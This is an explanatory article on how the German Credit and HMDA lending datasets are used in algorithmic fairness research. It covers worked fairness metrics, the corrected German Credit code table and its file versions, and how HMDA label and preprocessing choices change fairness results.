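# German Credit, HMDA and Home Credit in algorithmic fairness research: what the datasets contain and how preprocessing changes results

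## How lending datasets are used to test fairness

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions differ between groups of people, such as women and men or older and younger applicants. Lending is one of its standard test cases. Lenders have scored applicants with statistical models for decades, and a few datasets of past loans and applications are free to download. Researchers outside the banks can rarely examine a lender's own system, so they train their own model on one of these datasets and measure how its decisions differ between groups.

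A lending dataset is a table with one row per applicant and one column per fact, such as income, amount borrowed, type of job or age. The researcher picks one column as the label, the outcome the model learns to predict, such as whether a borrower repaid or a lender approved the application. Another column becomes the protected attribute, the personal characteristic, such as sex, race or age, used to divide applicants into groups. Most fairness measures need exactly two groups. The researcher calls the group they assume to be advantaged the privileged group, and the other the unprivileged group. The researcher then trains a classifier, a model that sorts rows into two classes, on some of the rows, uses it to predict the label for the rest, and compares its predictions for the two groups. The classifiers are mostly ordinary ones. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and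 Petrillo, 2025) found logistic regression in 31 of 95 studies and neural networks in 31, with some studies using both.

Friedler and colleagues found in 2019 that methods for reducing unfairness were sensitive to how the data was split into training and test rows, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026). In a small dataset, the split matters because the test set may include few people from a given group. In *The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems*, Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes (2019) set aside 30% of the German Credit dataset, or 300 loans. About 15% of the borrowers are under 25, so a test set of that size has about 45 of them.

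The researcher also has to specify which label value is favourable. *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* (Giang, Doan and colleagues, 2024) treats "good credit" as the positive class in German Credit but "bad credit" as the positive class in a file from a 2009 data-mining competition. If the gap between groups is calculated the same way in both, a value above zero means that the privileged group did better in German Credit but worse in the competition file.

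### The measures, on 100 invented borrowers

Suppose a dataset records whether 60 men and 40 women repaid their loans. A model then sorts the same 100 people into "approve" and "deny". Men are the privileged group.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 60 | 40 |
| Repaid | 45 | 25 |
| Repaid, and the model approves | 36 | 18 |
| Defaulted | 15 | 15 |
| Defaulted, and the model approves | 6 | 3 |
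| All approvals | 42 | 21 |

Write Y for the label (1 = repaid) and Ŷ for the model's prediction (1 = approve). The base rate of a group is the share of it that has the favourable label in the data:

base rate = P(Y = 1 | group)

For men this is 45/60, or 75%. For women it is 25/40, or 62.5%. The model plays no part in it.

The statistical parity difference is the gap between the groups in the rate of favourable outcomes:

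statistical parity difference = P(Ŷ = 1 | privileged) − P(Ŷ = 1 | unprivileged)

The model approves 70% of the men and 52.5% of the women, so the difference is 0.175. Zero would mean equal rates. Valentim and colleagues subtract the unprivileged group's rate from the privileged group's, so a positive difference means the model approves the privileged group more often. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) instead subtracts the lowest group rate from the highest, so the result is never negative and doesn't show which group has the lower rate.

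The disparate impact ratio divides the same two rates:

disparate impact ratio = P(Ŷ = 1 | unprivileged) / P(Ŷ = 1 | privileged)

The ratio here is 0.525/0.70 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, so this model fails. Valentim and colleagues add an upper limit of 1.25 (1/0.8) for cases where the unprivileged group has the higher rate.

Both measures also apply to the data alone, with Y in place of Ŷ. The invented borrowers then have a difference of 0.125 and a ratio of 0.83, which passes. The model widened the gap that was already in the records. In the German Credit rows that Valentim and colleagues kept for training, 62 of 105 borrowers under 25 had the good label, compared with 428 of 595 older borrowers. The difference is 0.129 and the ratio is 0.82, which narrowly passes.

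The number 0.8 comes from employment law. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US agencies adopted in 1978, according to the National Law Review. Its legal footing is now weak. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal statute on job discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, one of the four agencies, wants to rescind its part. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, but no such rule existed when the National Law Review reported this. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal was at the White House for review in October. Because the guidelines cover hiring and not loans, 0.8 has always been a borrowed convention in credit research,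 and researchers can keep using it whatever happens to the guidelines.

Neither the difference nor the ratio takes any account of who repaid. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, call this the main disadvantage of statistical parity. Equalized odds brings the label in. The true positive rate is the share of people with the favourable label whom the model approves, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), and the false positive rate is the share of people with the unfavourable label whom it approves anyway, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0). The equalized odds difference is the larger of the two gaps between the groups:

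equalized odds difference = max( |TPR privileged − TPR unprivileged|, |FPR privileged − FPR unprivileged| )

Among borrowers who repaid, the model approves 36/45 = 80% of the men and 18/25 = 72% of the women, a gap of 0.08. Among those who defaulted, it approves 6/15 = 40% of the men and 3/15 = 20% of the women, a gap of 0.20. The equalized odds difference is the larger of the two gaps, 0.20, so most of the disparity comes from approving more of the men who defaulted. Comparing accuracy would not reveal either gap, because it is 75% for both men and women.

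The two kinds of measure can disagree. A model that approved exactly the 70 people who repaid would have an equalized odds difference of zero but a statistical parity difference of 0.125, because the base rates differ. Whether that gap is unfair depends on what one thinks of the label. Someone who trusts the repayment records will say the gap only reflects a real difference in repayment. But if the label is a lender's past decision, and the lender turned down women who would have repaid, equalized odds counts those refusals as correct, and a model that reproduces the lender's decisions exactly will have an equalized odds difference of zero.

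Papers also compute equalized odds in different ways, so a fairness score is hard to interpret without its formula. Giang and colleagues and Le Quy and colleagues add the gaps in true and false positive rates, so their scale runs from 0 to 2 and the invented model scores 0.28. Simson and colleagues' formula for equalized odds uses only true positive rates, which gives 0.08. Most other papers call that quantity the equal opportunity difference. Average odds difference, the mean of the two gaps, would be 0.14. Of the 95 studies Nepomuceno and Petrillo counted, 26 used average odds difference or a related measure, 25 used statistical parity, 24 used equal opportunity and 13 used disparate impact.

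### Two meanings of "pre-processing"

"Pre-processing" has two meanings in this literature. In ordinary machine learning, it means preparing the data by, for example, filling in missing values, converting categories to numbers and dropping columns. In fairness research, it also refers to a family of algorithms that alter the training data to make the model fairer. Some change labels or give rows different weights. Another, the disparate impact remover, adjusts feature values to make the groups' distributions more similar while keeping each person's rank within their own group.

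Giang and colleagues distinguish "pre-processing" algorithms from "in-processing" algorithms, which build a fairness term or constraint into training, and "post-processing" algorithms, which usually change the finished model's predictions. All three are mitigation methods, meaning algorithms intended to reduce unfairness. The word "preprocessing" is better kept for its ordinary sense, which is everything done to the data before training for reasons other than fairness.

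Whether an operation counts as data preparation or bias mitigation depends on its purpose, and a few operations can be either. Valentim and colleagues study removing the protected attribute as a data preparation step. They also list removing it along with closely correlated columns, which they call "suppression", among the mitigation methods proposed in earlier work.

### What the researcher decides before training

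Before training a model, the researcher chooses which version of the dataset to use, which rows to keep, which column to use as the label, how to divide people into groups, which features to give the model, how to encode them as numbers, and how to handle missing values.

Simson and colleagues built FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets with software for loading them, and found that one dataset name often refers to several different files. "Bank Marketing", a popular set of Portuguese telemarketing records, is four files with different numbers of rows and columns. FairGround also has four entries for German Credit. Each has 1,000 rows, but two have 21 columns, a numeric version has 25, and a version that gives each category its own yes/no column has 65.

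Researchers also choose how to define the groups they compare. Valentim and colleagues divide German Credit borrowers at age 25. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) puts borrowers between 25 and 60 in one group and everyone else in the other. Both studies call the attribute "age", but a 65-year-old is grouped with 40-year-olds in the first and with 20-year-olds in the second.

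FairGround's options show the range of choices in the later steps. A user can keep all columns or only those that researchers commonly use. Where values are missing, the software can drop the column, drop the affected rows, or fill the blank with a median or a placeholder. Two protected attributes can stay separate or merge into one. Together, these options give dozens of ways to prepare a single file, and Simson and colleagues call their defaults transparent baselines, not correct answers.

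One such step can change the result of a fairness test. If four of the women whom the model denied in the invented example had left the income field blank, a researcher who drops incomplete rows would be left with 36 women, 21 of them approved (58.3%). The disparate impact ratio would rise from 0.75 to 0.83, and the model would pass the four-fifths rule even though none of its decisions had changed.

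Toolkits make these preprocessing steps easy to overlook. AI Fairness 360, an open-source package from IBM, supplies several popular datasets in a form ready for training. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) uses it for five datasets and describes them as needing no additional pre-processing or cleaning. The code runs without further work because the package's programmers had already decided which rows to keep, how to define groups and how to handle missing values. Papers often don't report these decisions.

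### A field that relies on a few files

In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) reviewed 558 articles on fairness from major conferences and workshops between 2014 and June 2021. They found 226 datasets, more than 100 of which appeared only once. The datasets that appeared most often were Adult (a US census extract for predicting who earns over $50,000 a year), COMPAS (records of American defendants and their risk scores for reoffending) and German Credit. Nepomuceno and Petrillo's mapping is more recent, with a literature search updated in September 2025.

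| Dataset | Fabris and colleagues, 558 articles | Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 95 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 118 (21%) | 48 (51%) |
| COMPAS | 81 (15%) | 30 (32%) |
| German Credit | 35 (6%) | 37 (39%) |

The two columns are not directly comparable because the surveys covered different research. Fabris and colleagues included work on faces, text and rankings, for which loan data is not useful, while Nepomuceno and Petrillo searched one database for papers on software and fairness. The higher figure in the right-hand column is therefore not evidence that the use of German Credit rose. The same three datasets rank highest in both counts. In September 2026, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* still described a field that mostly tests on one dataset at a time, usually one of those three.

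Fairness results do not carry over well from one dataset to another. Simson and colleagues tested seven mitigation methods and an untreated baseline on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, with five random splits each, for a total of 5,440 models. No method was consistently the best, and the ranking changed considerably from one combination to another.

Some researchers have begun to use more datasets. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (November 2026), which studies the advice that rejected applicants could get about changing a decision, uses 36 of FairGround's datasets. Four of the 36 are versions of the same 1,000 German loans. The paper doesn't use HMDA, even though HMDA is in FairGround and FairGround's selection algorithm put it in a group of five datasets chosen because mitigation methods behave so differently across them. Home Credit is not in FairGround.

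German Credit is a file of 1,000 West German loans from the 1970s, each labeled as good or bad credit. HMDA contains the records of American mortgage applications that lenders report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Home Credit is a set of loan applications from a competition on the data-science website Kaggle.

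## German Credit: 1,000 loans from the 1970s

A regional bank in southern Germany granted the loans in German Credit between 1973 and 1975. Fabris and colleagues, who traced the data's history, think the bank was most likely Hypo Bank, because Walter Häußler, the first known user of the data, worked there. Häußler analysed the loans for a doctoral thesis in the late 1970s and published on them in 1979. His aim was to study whether a bank could automate credit decisions.

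Statisticians in Germany then used the data for teaching. The University of Hamburg's *Datei Kredit.sav, Variablenbeschreibung und Umkodierungen*, a guide to one teaching copy, takes its description from the data archive of the statistics institute at Munich's Ludwig Maximilian University (LMU) and refers to a 1984 textbook. The data also spread abroad. Hans Hofmann, a professor in Hamburg, presumably gave the file to Statlog, a European project that compared classification algorithms. Someone at the University of Strathclyde in Scotland then passed it on to the UCI repository, a public archive of datasets at the University of California, Irvine, which released it in November 1994.

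The UCI copy became the standard one in fairness research. It came with no background on the loans, and some later descriptions got their origin wrong. Fairness Measures' *Datasets and Software for Detecting Algorithmic Discrimination* attributes the data to SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and describes it as including applicants' credit scores. The file has no credit scores, but it does record whether each borrower repaid as agreed.

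### What the file records

Each row has 20 variables and a label. Four variables describe the loan: its purpose, amount and duration, and the instalments as a share of disposable income. Seven cover the borrower's finances: checking account, savings, credit history, number of loans at this bank, instalment plans elsewhere, any co-borrower or guarantor, and most valuable property. The other nine are age, a combined code for sex and marital status, type of job, time in the job, time at the current address, housing, number of dependants, whether the borrower had a telephone, and whether the borrower was a foreign worker.

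WU Vienna's *Description of the German credit dataset*, a copy of the original documentation, lists seven of the 20 variables as numerical, but only three are: duration (4 to 72 months), age (19 to 75) and amount. The other four are codes for ranges. For example, in the column for the number of loans at the bank, a 2 means two or three loans and a 3 means four or five. The amounts were also changed by an unknown transformation that preserves their order, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019).

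The label divides the loans into 700 good and 300 bad. A loan is good if the borrower paid every instalment on time. Bad loans range from those paid late to those in default, so a model trained on this label predicts repayment problems in general rather than default alone.

The documentation also includes a cost matrix, a table of how much each kind of mistake costs:

| | Model predicts good | Model predicts bad |
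|---|---|---|
| Loan was good | 0 | 1 |
| Loan was bad | 5 | 0 |

The dataset's cost matrix makes accepting a bad risk five times as costly as refusing a good one. If p is the probability that a loan turns out bad, approving it has an expected cost of 5p and refusing it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Approval has the lower expected cost only when p is below 1/6, or about 17%. A classifier that picks the more likely class approves anyone with p below 50%, including many borrowers for whom refusal has the lower expected cost.

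The choice also affects which model looks good. Approving all 1,000 borrowers is right 70% of the time but incurs 1,500 penalty points, while refusing all of them is right 30% of the time and incurs 700. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* says the matrix is required. Many papers nevertheless report plain accuracy, which is hard to raise much above the 70% achieved by approving everyone. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025), logistic regression reached 73.7% and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, reached 69.4%.

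### Approved borrowers only, with extra bad loans

Each of the 1,000 rows in German Credit is a loan that the bank made. A clerk had already judged every borrower creditworthy, and the people whom the clerks turned away are not in the file. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) and *Comparing Credit Risk Estimates in the Gen-AI Era* (2025) incorrectly describe the rows as applications.

The base rate in German Credit is therefore the share of good loans among approved borrowers, which may be far from the share of all applicants who would have repaid. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) analyses records from another German bank, which received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000. Of the accepted applicants, 169 (4.2%) defaulted. Nobody knows how the other 5,780 would have done, so the default rate among all applicants could have been anywhere from 1.7%, if all of them had repaid, to 61%,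 if none had. It would probably have been above 4.2%, since the bank rejected the people it thought most likely to default.

Clerks may have held some groups to a higher standard, which could mislead fairness researchers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 70 in each group would repay. The clerk approves 80 men, of whom 64 repay, but only 40 women, of whom 38 repay. The base rate of repayment among approved applicants would then be 80% for men and 95% for women. A researcher would conclude that women had the advantage, although the clerk refused 32 women who would have repaid and only six such men. German Credit doesn't include refused applicants, so researchers can't use it to check whether the bank's approvals were fair. Fabris and colleagues point out that the problem is smaller if the model is meant for a second check on people whom a clerk has already approved.

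The second kind of selection was deliberate. The sample contains a far higher share of bad loans than the bank actually had, so that a classifier would have enough of them to learn from. The 70% base rate therefore doesn't show how often the bank's customers repaid their loans.

If the sampling was random within the good loans and within the bad loans, its effect on the groups is easy to work out. Every group's odds of a good loan in the file differ from its real odds by the same factor:

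real odds in a group = k × (good loans in the group / bad loans in the group)

where k is the bank's real ratio of good to bad loans divided by 700/300. Because k is the same for everyone, the ratio between two groups' odds survives the oversampling. The statistical parity difference and the disparate impact ratio do not.

Valentim and colleagues compared borrowers under 25 with older ones and found a difference of 0.129 and a ratio of 0.82. If the real share of bad loans had been 4.2%, as at the other German bank, k would be about 9.7. The base rates would then be 93.3% and 96.1%, the difference 0.028 and the ratio 0.97. The exact figures are illustrative, because the 4.2% comes from another bank and counts only defaults. But a dataset that barely passes the four-fifths rule as sampled could pass it easily at the bank's real mix of loans.

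True and false positive rates are safer because each is calculated from only the good loans or only the bad ones, so oversampling alone doesn't change a finished model's equalized odds difference. But a model trained on data with 30% bad loans will overestimate the risk of ordinary borrowers unless someone corrects for it. Oversampling also distorts the costs. With 4.2% bad loans, approving 1,000 borrowers would cost about 210 points and refusing them about 960, so approving everyone would be cheaper at the bank, even though refusing everyone is cheaper in the file.

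### Grömping's correction

The Statlog version stores most facts as codes, such as A14, which are explained in a code table. In 2019 Ulrike Grömping, a statistician at the Beuth University of Applied Sciences in Berlin, reported that this table was wrong for several variables (*South German Credit Data: Correcting a Widely Used Data Set*). The most conspicuous error was in the foreign worker column, where "yes" and "no" were reversed, so fewer than 5% of a southern German bank's borrowers appeared to be German.

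The German teaching copy has the correct meanings, along with the percentages of good and bad loans in each category. From those percentages one can work out how many borrowers each mistake affects:

| Variable | Meaning in the Statlog table | Corrected meaning | Borrowers | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking account | Below 0 DM | No checking account | 274 | 49% |
| | 0 to under 200 DM | Zero balance or overdrawn | 269 | 39% |
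| | 200 DM or more, or regular salary | 0 to under 200 DM | 63 | 22% |
| | No checking account | 200 DM or more, or regular salary | 394 | 12% |
| Credit history | No loans, or all repaid | Slow repayment in the past | 40 | 63% |
| | All loans at this bank repaid | Critical account, or loans elsewhere | 49 | 57% |
| | Existing loans repaid so far | No loans, or all repaid | 530 | 32% |
| | Delays in the past | Existing loans repaid so far | 88 | 32% |
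| | Critical account, or loans elsewhere | All loans at this bank repaid | 293 | 17% |
| Foreign worker | Yes | No | 963 | 31% |
| | No | Yes | 37 | 11% |

With the Statlog table, customers with a critical account look like the bank's safest borrowers, and people who had repaid every earlier loan look like the riskiest. Several other variables have similar errors. About 71% of the borrowers rented their homes, but the Statlog table lists them as owners. Loan purposes are off by one place, so the 280 loans for furniture appear as loans for radios and televisions. Whoever compiled the table seems to have noticed a problem with the purposes, because the entry for one unused code reads "vacation - does not exist?". In the corrected table, the unused code is education, and nine borrowers took out a loan for a holiday.

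The numbering of the codes may explain some of the confusion. According to the University of Hamburg, the codes are points that experienced loan officers gave to each answer, so they do not always run in the order an outsider would expect. For instance, having no checking account scores 1, which is lower than the score for an overdrawn account.

The corrected meanings are not always more intuitive. In the corrected table, 44% of borrowers who owned a house or land had bad loans, compared with 21% of those with no known property. The Statlog table swaps these two groups, which seems more plausible. The main evidence for the correction is therefore the German sources rather than the plausibility of each result.

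None of this changes a classifier's predictions, accuracy or error rates, provided that the researcher treats the codes as arbitrary labels. Researchers usually give each code its own yes/no column. The model then learns that borrowers with a 1 in the A14 column rarely have bad loans, whether A14 stands for "no checking account" or "200 DM or more".

Using the code table to prepare the data can change the scores. Suppose a researcher replaces the four checking account codes with a number that rises with wealth, from 0 for no account to 3 for 200 DM or more. With the Statlog table, the borrowers with the most money would get a 0 and those with no account a 1. A linear model fitted to this misordered scale would make different predictions from one fitted to the correct scale.

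The error in the Statlog table affects how results are interpreted when foreign worker is treated as a protected attribute, as it is in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025). In the data, 69.3% of the 963 borrowers in the larger group had good loans, compared with 89.2% of the 37 in the smaller group. The Statlog table wrongly identifies the larger group as foreign workers, which gives a disparate impact ratio of 0.78 and fails the four-fifths rule. With the correct table, the ratio is 1.29 in the foreign workers' favour. This result is fragile, since only four of the 37 foreign workers had bad loans. *Comparing Credit Risk Estimates in the Gen-AI Era* introduces a different problem by calling the variable "foreign_born". The German column name is short for *Gastarbeiter*, or guest worker, which is a narrower category.

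Studies that explain a model or explore the data face the same problem. Le Quy and colleagues found that the loan amount has a direct effect on the instalment rate, which the Statlog documentation describes as a percentage of disposable income. But a 1 in that column means 35% or more and a 4 means under 20%, so anyone who reads the numbers as percentages will get the direction of the relationship backwards. The risk is greater when researchers turn the records into prose. In *Representation Fidelity*, Elstner and Potthast (2026) built 30,000 synthetic self-descriptions from the German Credit records. They reasonably consider the age of the data and the oversampling less of a concern for their purpose than for credit scoring, but an error in the code table would carry over into such texts.

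### The versions in circulation

The correction didn't replace the old file. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) reprints the uncorrected code table, and *First-See-Then-Design* was still using the Statlog version in 2026. Four main versions are now available, all with the same 1,000 loans:

| Version | Variables | Label | Meaning of the codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statlog file | 20 | 1 good, 2 bad | Wrong for several variables |
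| Statlog numeric edition | 24 | 1 good, 2 bad | Same errors, and harder to see |
| Simplified file | 9 | None, or added later | Wrong meanings written out as words |
| South German Credit | 20 | 1 good, 0 bad | Corrected |

Hofmann supplied the first file. Strathclyde made the numeric edition for algorithms that can't handle categories by turning some variables into integers and adding yes/no columns for others. The Statlog project used this edition. OpenML, a site for sharing datasets, has carried the first file as "credit-g" since 2014, with the labels changed to the words "good" and "bad" (OpenML, *credit-g*, 2014).

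The simplified file is popular on Kaggle and also appears on OpenML. According to OpenML's *German-Credit-Risk* (2022), its creator found the original "almost impossible to understand" and wrote a script to turn the codes into words. The script kept nine variables and dropped those the creator considered unimportant or obscure, including credit history, even though the share of bad loans ranges from 17% to 63% across credit history categories. The file has a sex column, which can't be derived from the original joint code. It also leaves the checking account blank for 394 people, exactly the number who had at least 200 DM or a regular salary coming in.

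The lack of the original documentation led to new errors. The job column in the simplified file records skill on a scale from 0 (unskilled and non-resident) to 3 (highly skilled). Both *Be Intentional About Fairness!* and *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) treat it as the number of jobs a person holds. The second paper used a Kaggle variant that adds the missing label.

South German Credit is the version to use for work that depends on what the variables mean. Grömping based it on the Munich copy, which Open Data LMU hosts as "kredit.asc". UCI released it in November 2019, and the *South German Credit Data* page of the R package liver points to a further UCI release from 2020, labelled an update. Code written for the Statlog file needs changes to run correctly on South German Credit, which codes a bad loan as 0 instead of 2.

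A file's name doesn't reliably identify its version. MaRDI portal's *German-Credit-Data* (2022) lists a copy with 21 numeric columns, although its description still mentions 20 categorical or symbolic attributes. The number of rows can also vary between papers. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) reports a sample size of 800 for German Credit.

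## HMDA: mortgage applications and what lenders decided

The HMDA mortgage records include applicants whom lenders turned away, whereas German Credit contains only people whom a bank accepted and records whether they repaid. Researchers can use HMDA to find out whether lenders refused some groups more often, but not whether the people they refused would have repaid, because it has no repayment data.

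Congress passed the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act in 1975 to improve public access to mortgage information, according to *A Unified Credit Expansion Theory on Housing Cycle* (2026). At first, lenders reported only totals for each neighbourhood. In 1989 Congress added applicants' race, sex and income to the reporting requirements, and since 1990 lenders have filed a separate record for each application. The data's two main purposes now are to show whether lenders meet the housing needs of their communities and to help identify possible discrimination.

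The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the housing crisis, led to a further expansion of the data, starting with applications from 2018. In *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data*, an analysis for the news site The Markup, Martinez counts more than 50 new columns in the public file. They include the applicant's age, the debt-to-income ratio (monthly debt payments as a share of monthly income) and the combined loan-to-value ratio (total borrowing against the property as a share of its value).

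Most lenders now also have to give one to four reasons for a denial, which used to be optional for many of them. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) lists the nine codes: debt-to-income ratio, employment history, credit history, collateral, insufficient cash, unverifiable information, incomplete application, mortgage insurance denied, and "other".

### Who reports and what the public can see

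In 2019, more than 5,500 lenders reported over 17 million applications. The number rises and falls with the housing market, and the 2023 file has only about 10 million. Estimates of coverage range from 80% to 92% of US mortgages, with better coverage in cities than in rural areas.

Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule for 2026, the smallest banks and credit unions, those with assets of $59 million or less at the end of 2025, don't have to collect data. The CFPB, which publishes the data, raises this threshold with inflation, and it was previously $58 million. In February the CFPB (2026) sought an extension of the whole collection. Lenders file each year's records by 1 March of the following year, so 2025 is the latest full year they have reported.

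The most important detail missing from the public file is the credit score. Lenders report it to the government, but the public can see only which scoring model produced it. The CFPB withholds the score because it could help someone identify the applicant. For the same reason, it withholds the property's address, the dates of the application and the decision, and the result from any automated underwriting system, the software that many lenders use to assess applications. Researchers within the Federal Reserve System can use a confidential version that includes these details. *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market* (Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues, 2025) uses that version.

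The CFPB also makes some public fields less precise. Age appears only in ranges. Debt-to-income ratios from 36% to 49% appear as whole numbers, while the rest appear as ranges: below 20%, 20% to 30%, 30% to 36%, 50% to 60%, or above 60%. Researchers have to convert this mixture into a form a model can use. Martinez sorted the values into four categories, with breaks at 36%, 43% and 50%. Rathod, Chande and Nagda (2026), in *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning*, replaced each range with its midpoint. The range above 60% has no midpoint, so they had to choose a number for it. The average ratio of 63.6% that they report for one group of applicants depends on that choice.

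Other values are missing because some smaller lenders must report applications but can legally leave out the fields added in 2018. Those fields then contain the word "Exempt" instead of a number.

### Turning eight outcomes into two

The "action taken" field, which says what happened to an application, has eight codes. A fairness test usually needs a label with two values, so the researcher has to decide which codes mean "approved", which mean "denied" and which to drop. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, made different choices from most others:

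| Action taken | Martinez; Rathod and colleagues | Elzayn and colleagues | Samad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Loan originated (the lender made the loan) | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| 2. Approved, but the applicant did not accept | Dropped | Approved | Approved |
| 3. Denied | Denied | Denied | Denied |
| 4. Withdrawn by the applicant | Dropped | Dropped | No label |
| 5. Closed as incomplete | Dropped | Dropped | No label |
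| 6. Loan purchased from another lender | Dropped | Dropped | Approved |
| 7. Preapproval request denied | Dropped | Dropped | Denied |
| 8. Preapproval request approved but not accepted | Dropped | Dropped | Approved |

Martinez kept only originated and denied applications because researchers and advocates considered the other outcomes less clear. An applicant who declines an approved loan may have found a better offer or found the terms too expensive. Withdrawals are also ambiguous, since Martinez's interviewees said that some lenders had kept their rejection rates low by delaying decisions until applicants gave up and withdrew.

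Purchased loans are the hardest to justify counting as approvals. The buyer takes over a loan that another lender has already approved, so there is no group of refused applicants to compare it with. The same loan can also appear twice, once when the first lender makes it and again when the second buys it.

An invented example shows how much the choice of label can matter. Suppose that lenders receive 1,000 applications from white people and 1,000 from Black people:

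| Outcome | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Originated | 700 | 520 |
| Approved but not accepted | 30 | 30 |
| Denied | 100 | 220 |
| Withdrawn or incomplete | 170 | 230 |

Suppose a dataset contains mortgage applications from 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants. If a researcher keeps only the originated and denied applications, the approval rates are 87.5% for white applicants and 70.3% for Black applicants. The disparate impact ratio is 0.803, which barely passes the four-fifths rule. Counting approved but unaccepted applications as approvals raises the ratio to 0.81. If lenders also bought 200 loans to white borrowers and 80 to Black borrowers, counting those as approvals too raises it to 0.82. If the researcher instead excludes the purchased loans and divides approvals by all 1,000 applicants in each group, the rates are 73% and 55%, and the ratio of 0.75 fails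 the rule.

Keeping only originated loans and denied applications, as is usual, also discards a lot of data. Rathod and colleagues started with 204,100 records from the Chicago area and had 134,894 left after this step, a loss of about a third. They lost more when they removed applicants with no recorded race, sex or ethnicity.

The action taken also affects which features a model can use. Lenders report an interest rate only for loans they made, so a researcher who includes that column and drops incomplete rows will delete every denied application. If the researcher fills in the blanks instead, a model may learn that a filled-in rate means "denied", and its accuracy will look far better than it could be for a new applicant.

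### When denial is the positive class

Many HMDA studies predict denials, so they code a denial as 1 and an approval as 0. This reverses the sign of the statistical parity difference but not its size. The true positive rate becomes the share of the lender's denials that the model predicts correctly, which is one minus the false positive rate with approval as 1. The gaps in true and false positive rates therefore swap places. The equalized odds difference stays the same because it is the larger of the two gaps, but the equal opportunity difference changes because it uses only the true positive rate.

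The ratio of two denial rates can also give a very different impression from the ratio of two approval rates. Rathod and colleagues sorted their Chicago applicants into five clusters with similar income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio, then compared groups within each cluster. Two of the results for Black and white applicants were:

| Cluster | Black applicants denied | White applicants denied | Gap | Ratio of approval rates | Ratio of denial rates |
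|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high debts | 84.9% | 76.8% | 8 points | 0.65 | 1.1 |
| High incomes | 25.0% | 9.0% | 16 points | 0.82 | 2.8 |

The first cluster fails the four-fifths rule and the second passes, although the gap between the groups' approval rates is twice as large in the second. When lenders approve few people in either group, a small gap is a large fraction of the approval rate. The disparate impact ratio uses approval rates, so a study that trains on denials has to convert them to approval rates first, as Rathod and colleagues did.

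### A decision is not a repayment

Whichever codes a researcher chooses, the label records what a lender decided. A model that predicts it accurately reproduces lenders' past decisions, including any discrimination in them. High accuracy on HMDA data therefore can't show that a model can identify people who will repay.

Samad and colleagues deal with this by assumption. They used national data from 2021 to repeat an analysis that Lee and Floridi had carried out on 2011 data, and like them they treat the records as the product of "a perfectly informed market". All approved loans would have been repaid, in this assumption, and all denied loans would have ended in default. They then imagine a single lender with $1 billion to lend, which ranks applicants by their predicted chance of repayment and lends until the money runs out. The expected value of a loan is

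EV = P × R − (1 − P) × L

where P is the probability of repayment, R is the amount repaid, and L is the loss if the borrower defaults. Their assumptions remove the second term and leave P × R. For P they use the model's accuracy. A model therefore earns more money in this simulation the more closely it agrees with the lenders of 2021, whether or not those lenders were right.

Random forest, another method based on many decision trees, had the highest expected value when the researchers left race out, but it also denied more Black applicants than most of the other models. Samad and colleagues present their results as a starting point and acknowledge that their assumptions are simplified. Both halves of the main assumption are false. Elzayn and colleagues found that 2.9% of borrowers in their data defaulted within two years, and that some people denied by one lender were approved by another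 and then repaid.

### Linking HMDA to repayment records

Since HMDA has no repayment data, some researchers add it from another source. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) combines public HMDA records from 2018 with data from Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders. Freddie Mac publishes credit scores and monthly payment histories, which the public HMDA records lack. It doesn't publish the borrower's race or sex, so those come from HMDA.

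The two sources have no shared loan number, so Fang and colleagues matched loans on the first three digits of the ZIP code, whether the owner lived in the property, loan purpose, balance and interest rate. They used only 30-year fixed-rate mortgages and kept a match only if its combination of values appeared exactly once in each dataset. This protects against false matches but favours loans with unusual details, so the matched loans are not a random sample of mortgages.

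They matched 16,250 loans, of which 9,195 had a borrower recorded as male or female. The label is now repayment, and a borrower who fell at least 90 days behind counts as a default:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 3,794 | 5,401 |
| Defaulted | 262 (6.9%) | 369 (6.8%) |
| Average income | $88,000 | $131,000 |
| Average loan balance | $193,000 | $223,000 |

The base rates are almost identical, so the disparate impact ratio in the data is 0.999. Fang and colleagues instead compared how much rejected women and men would have to change to get approved. They measured this as the smallest weighted change in income, debts and other features that would move a person across the model's cutoff. Rejected women needed larger changes than rejected men, even when the model met standard fairness criteria. Penalizing this gap during training reduced it by up to 60%, with almost no effect on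 how well the model ranked borrowers by risk.

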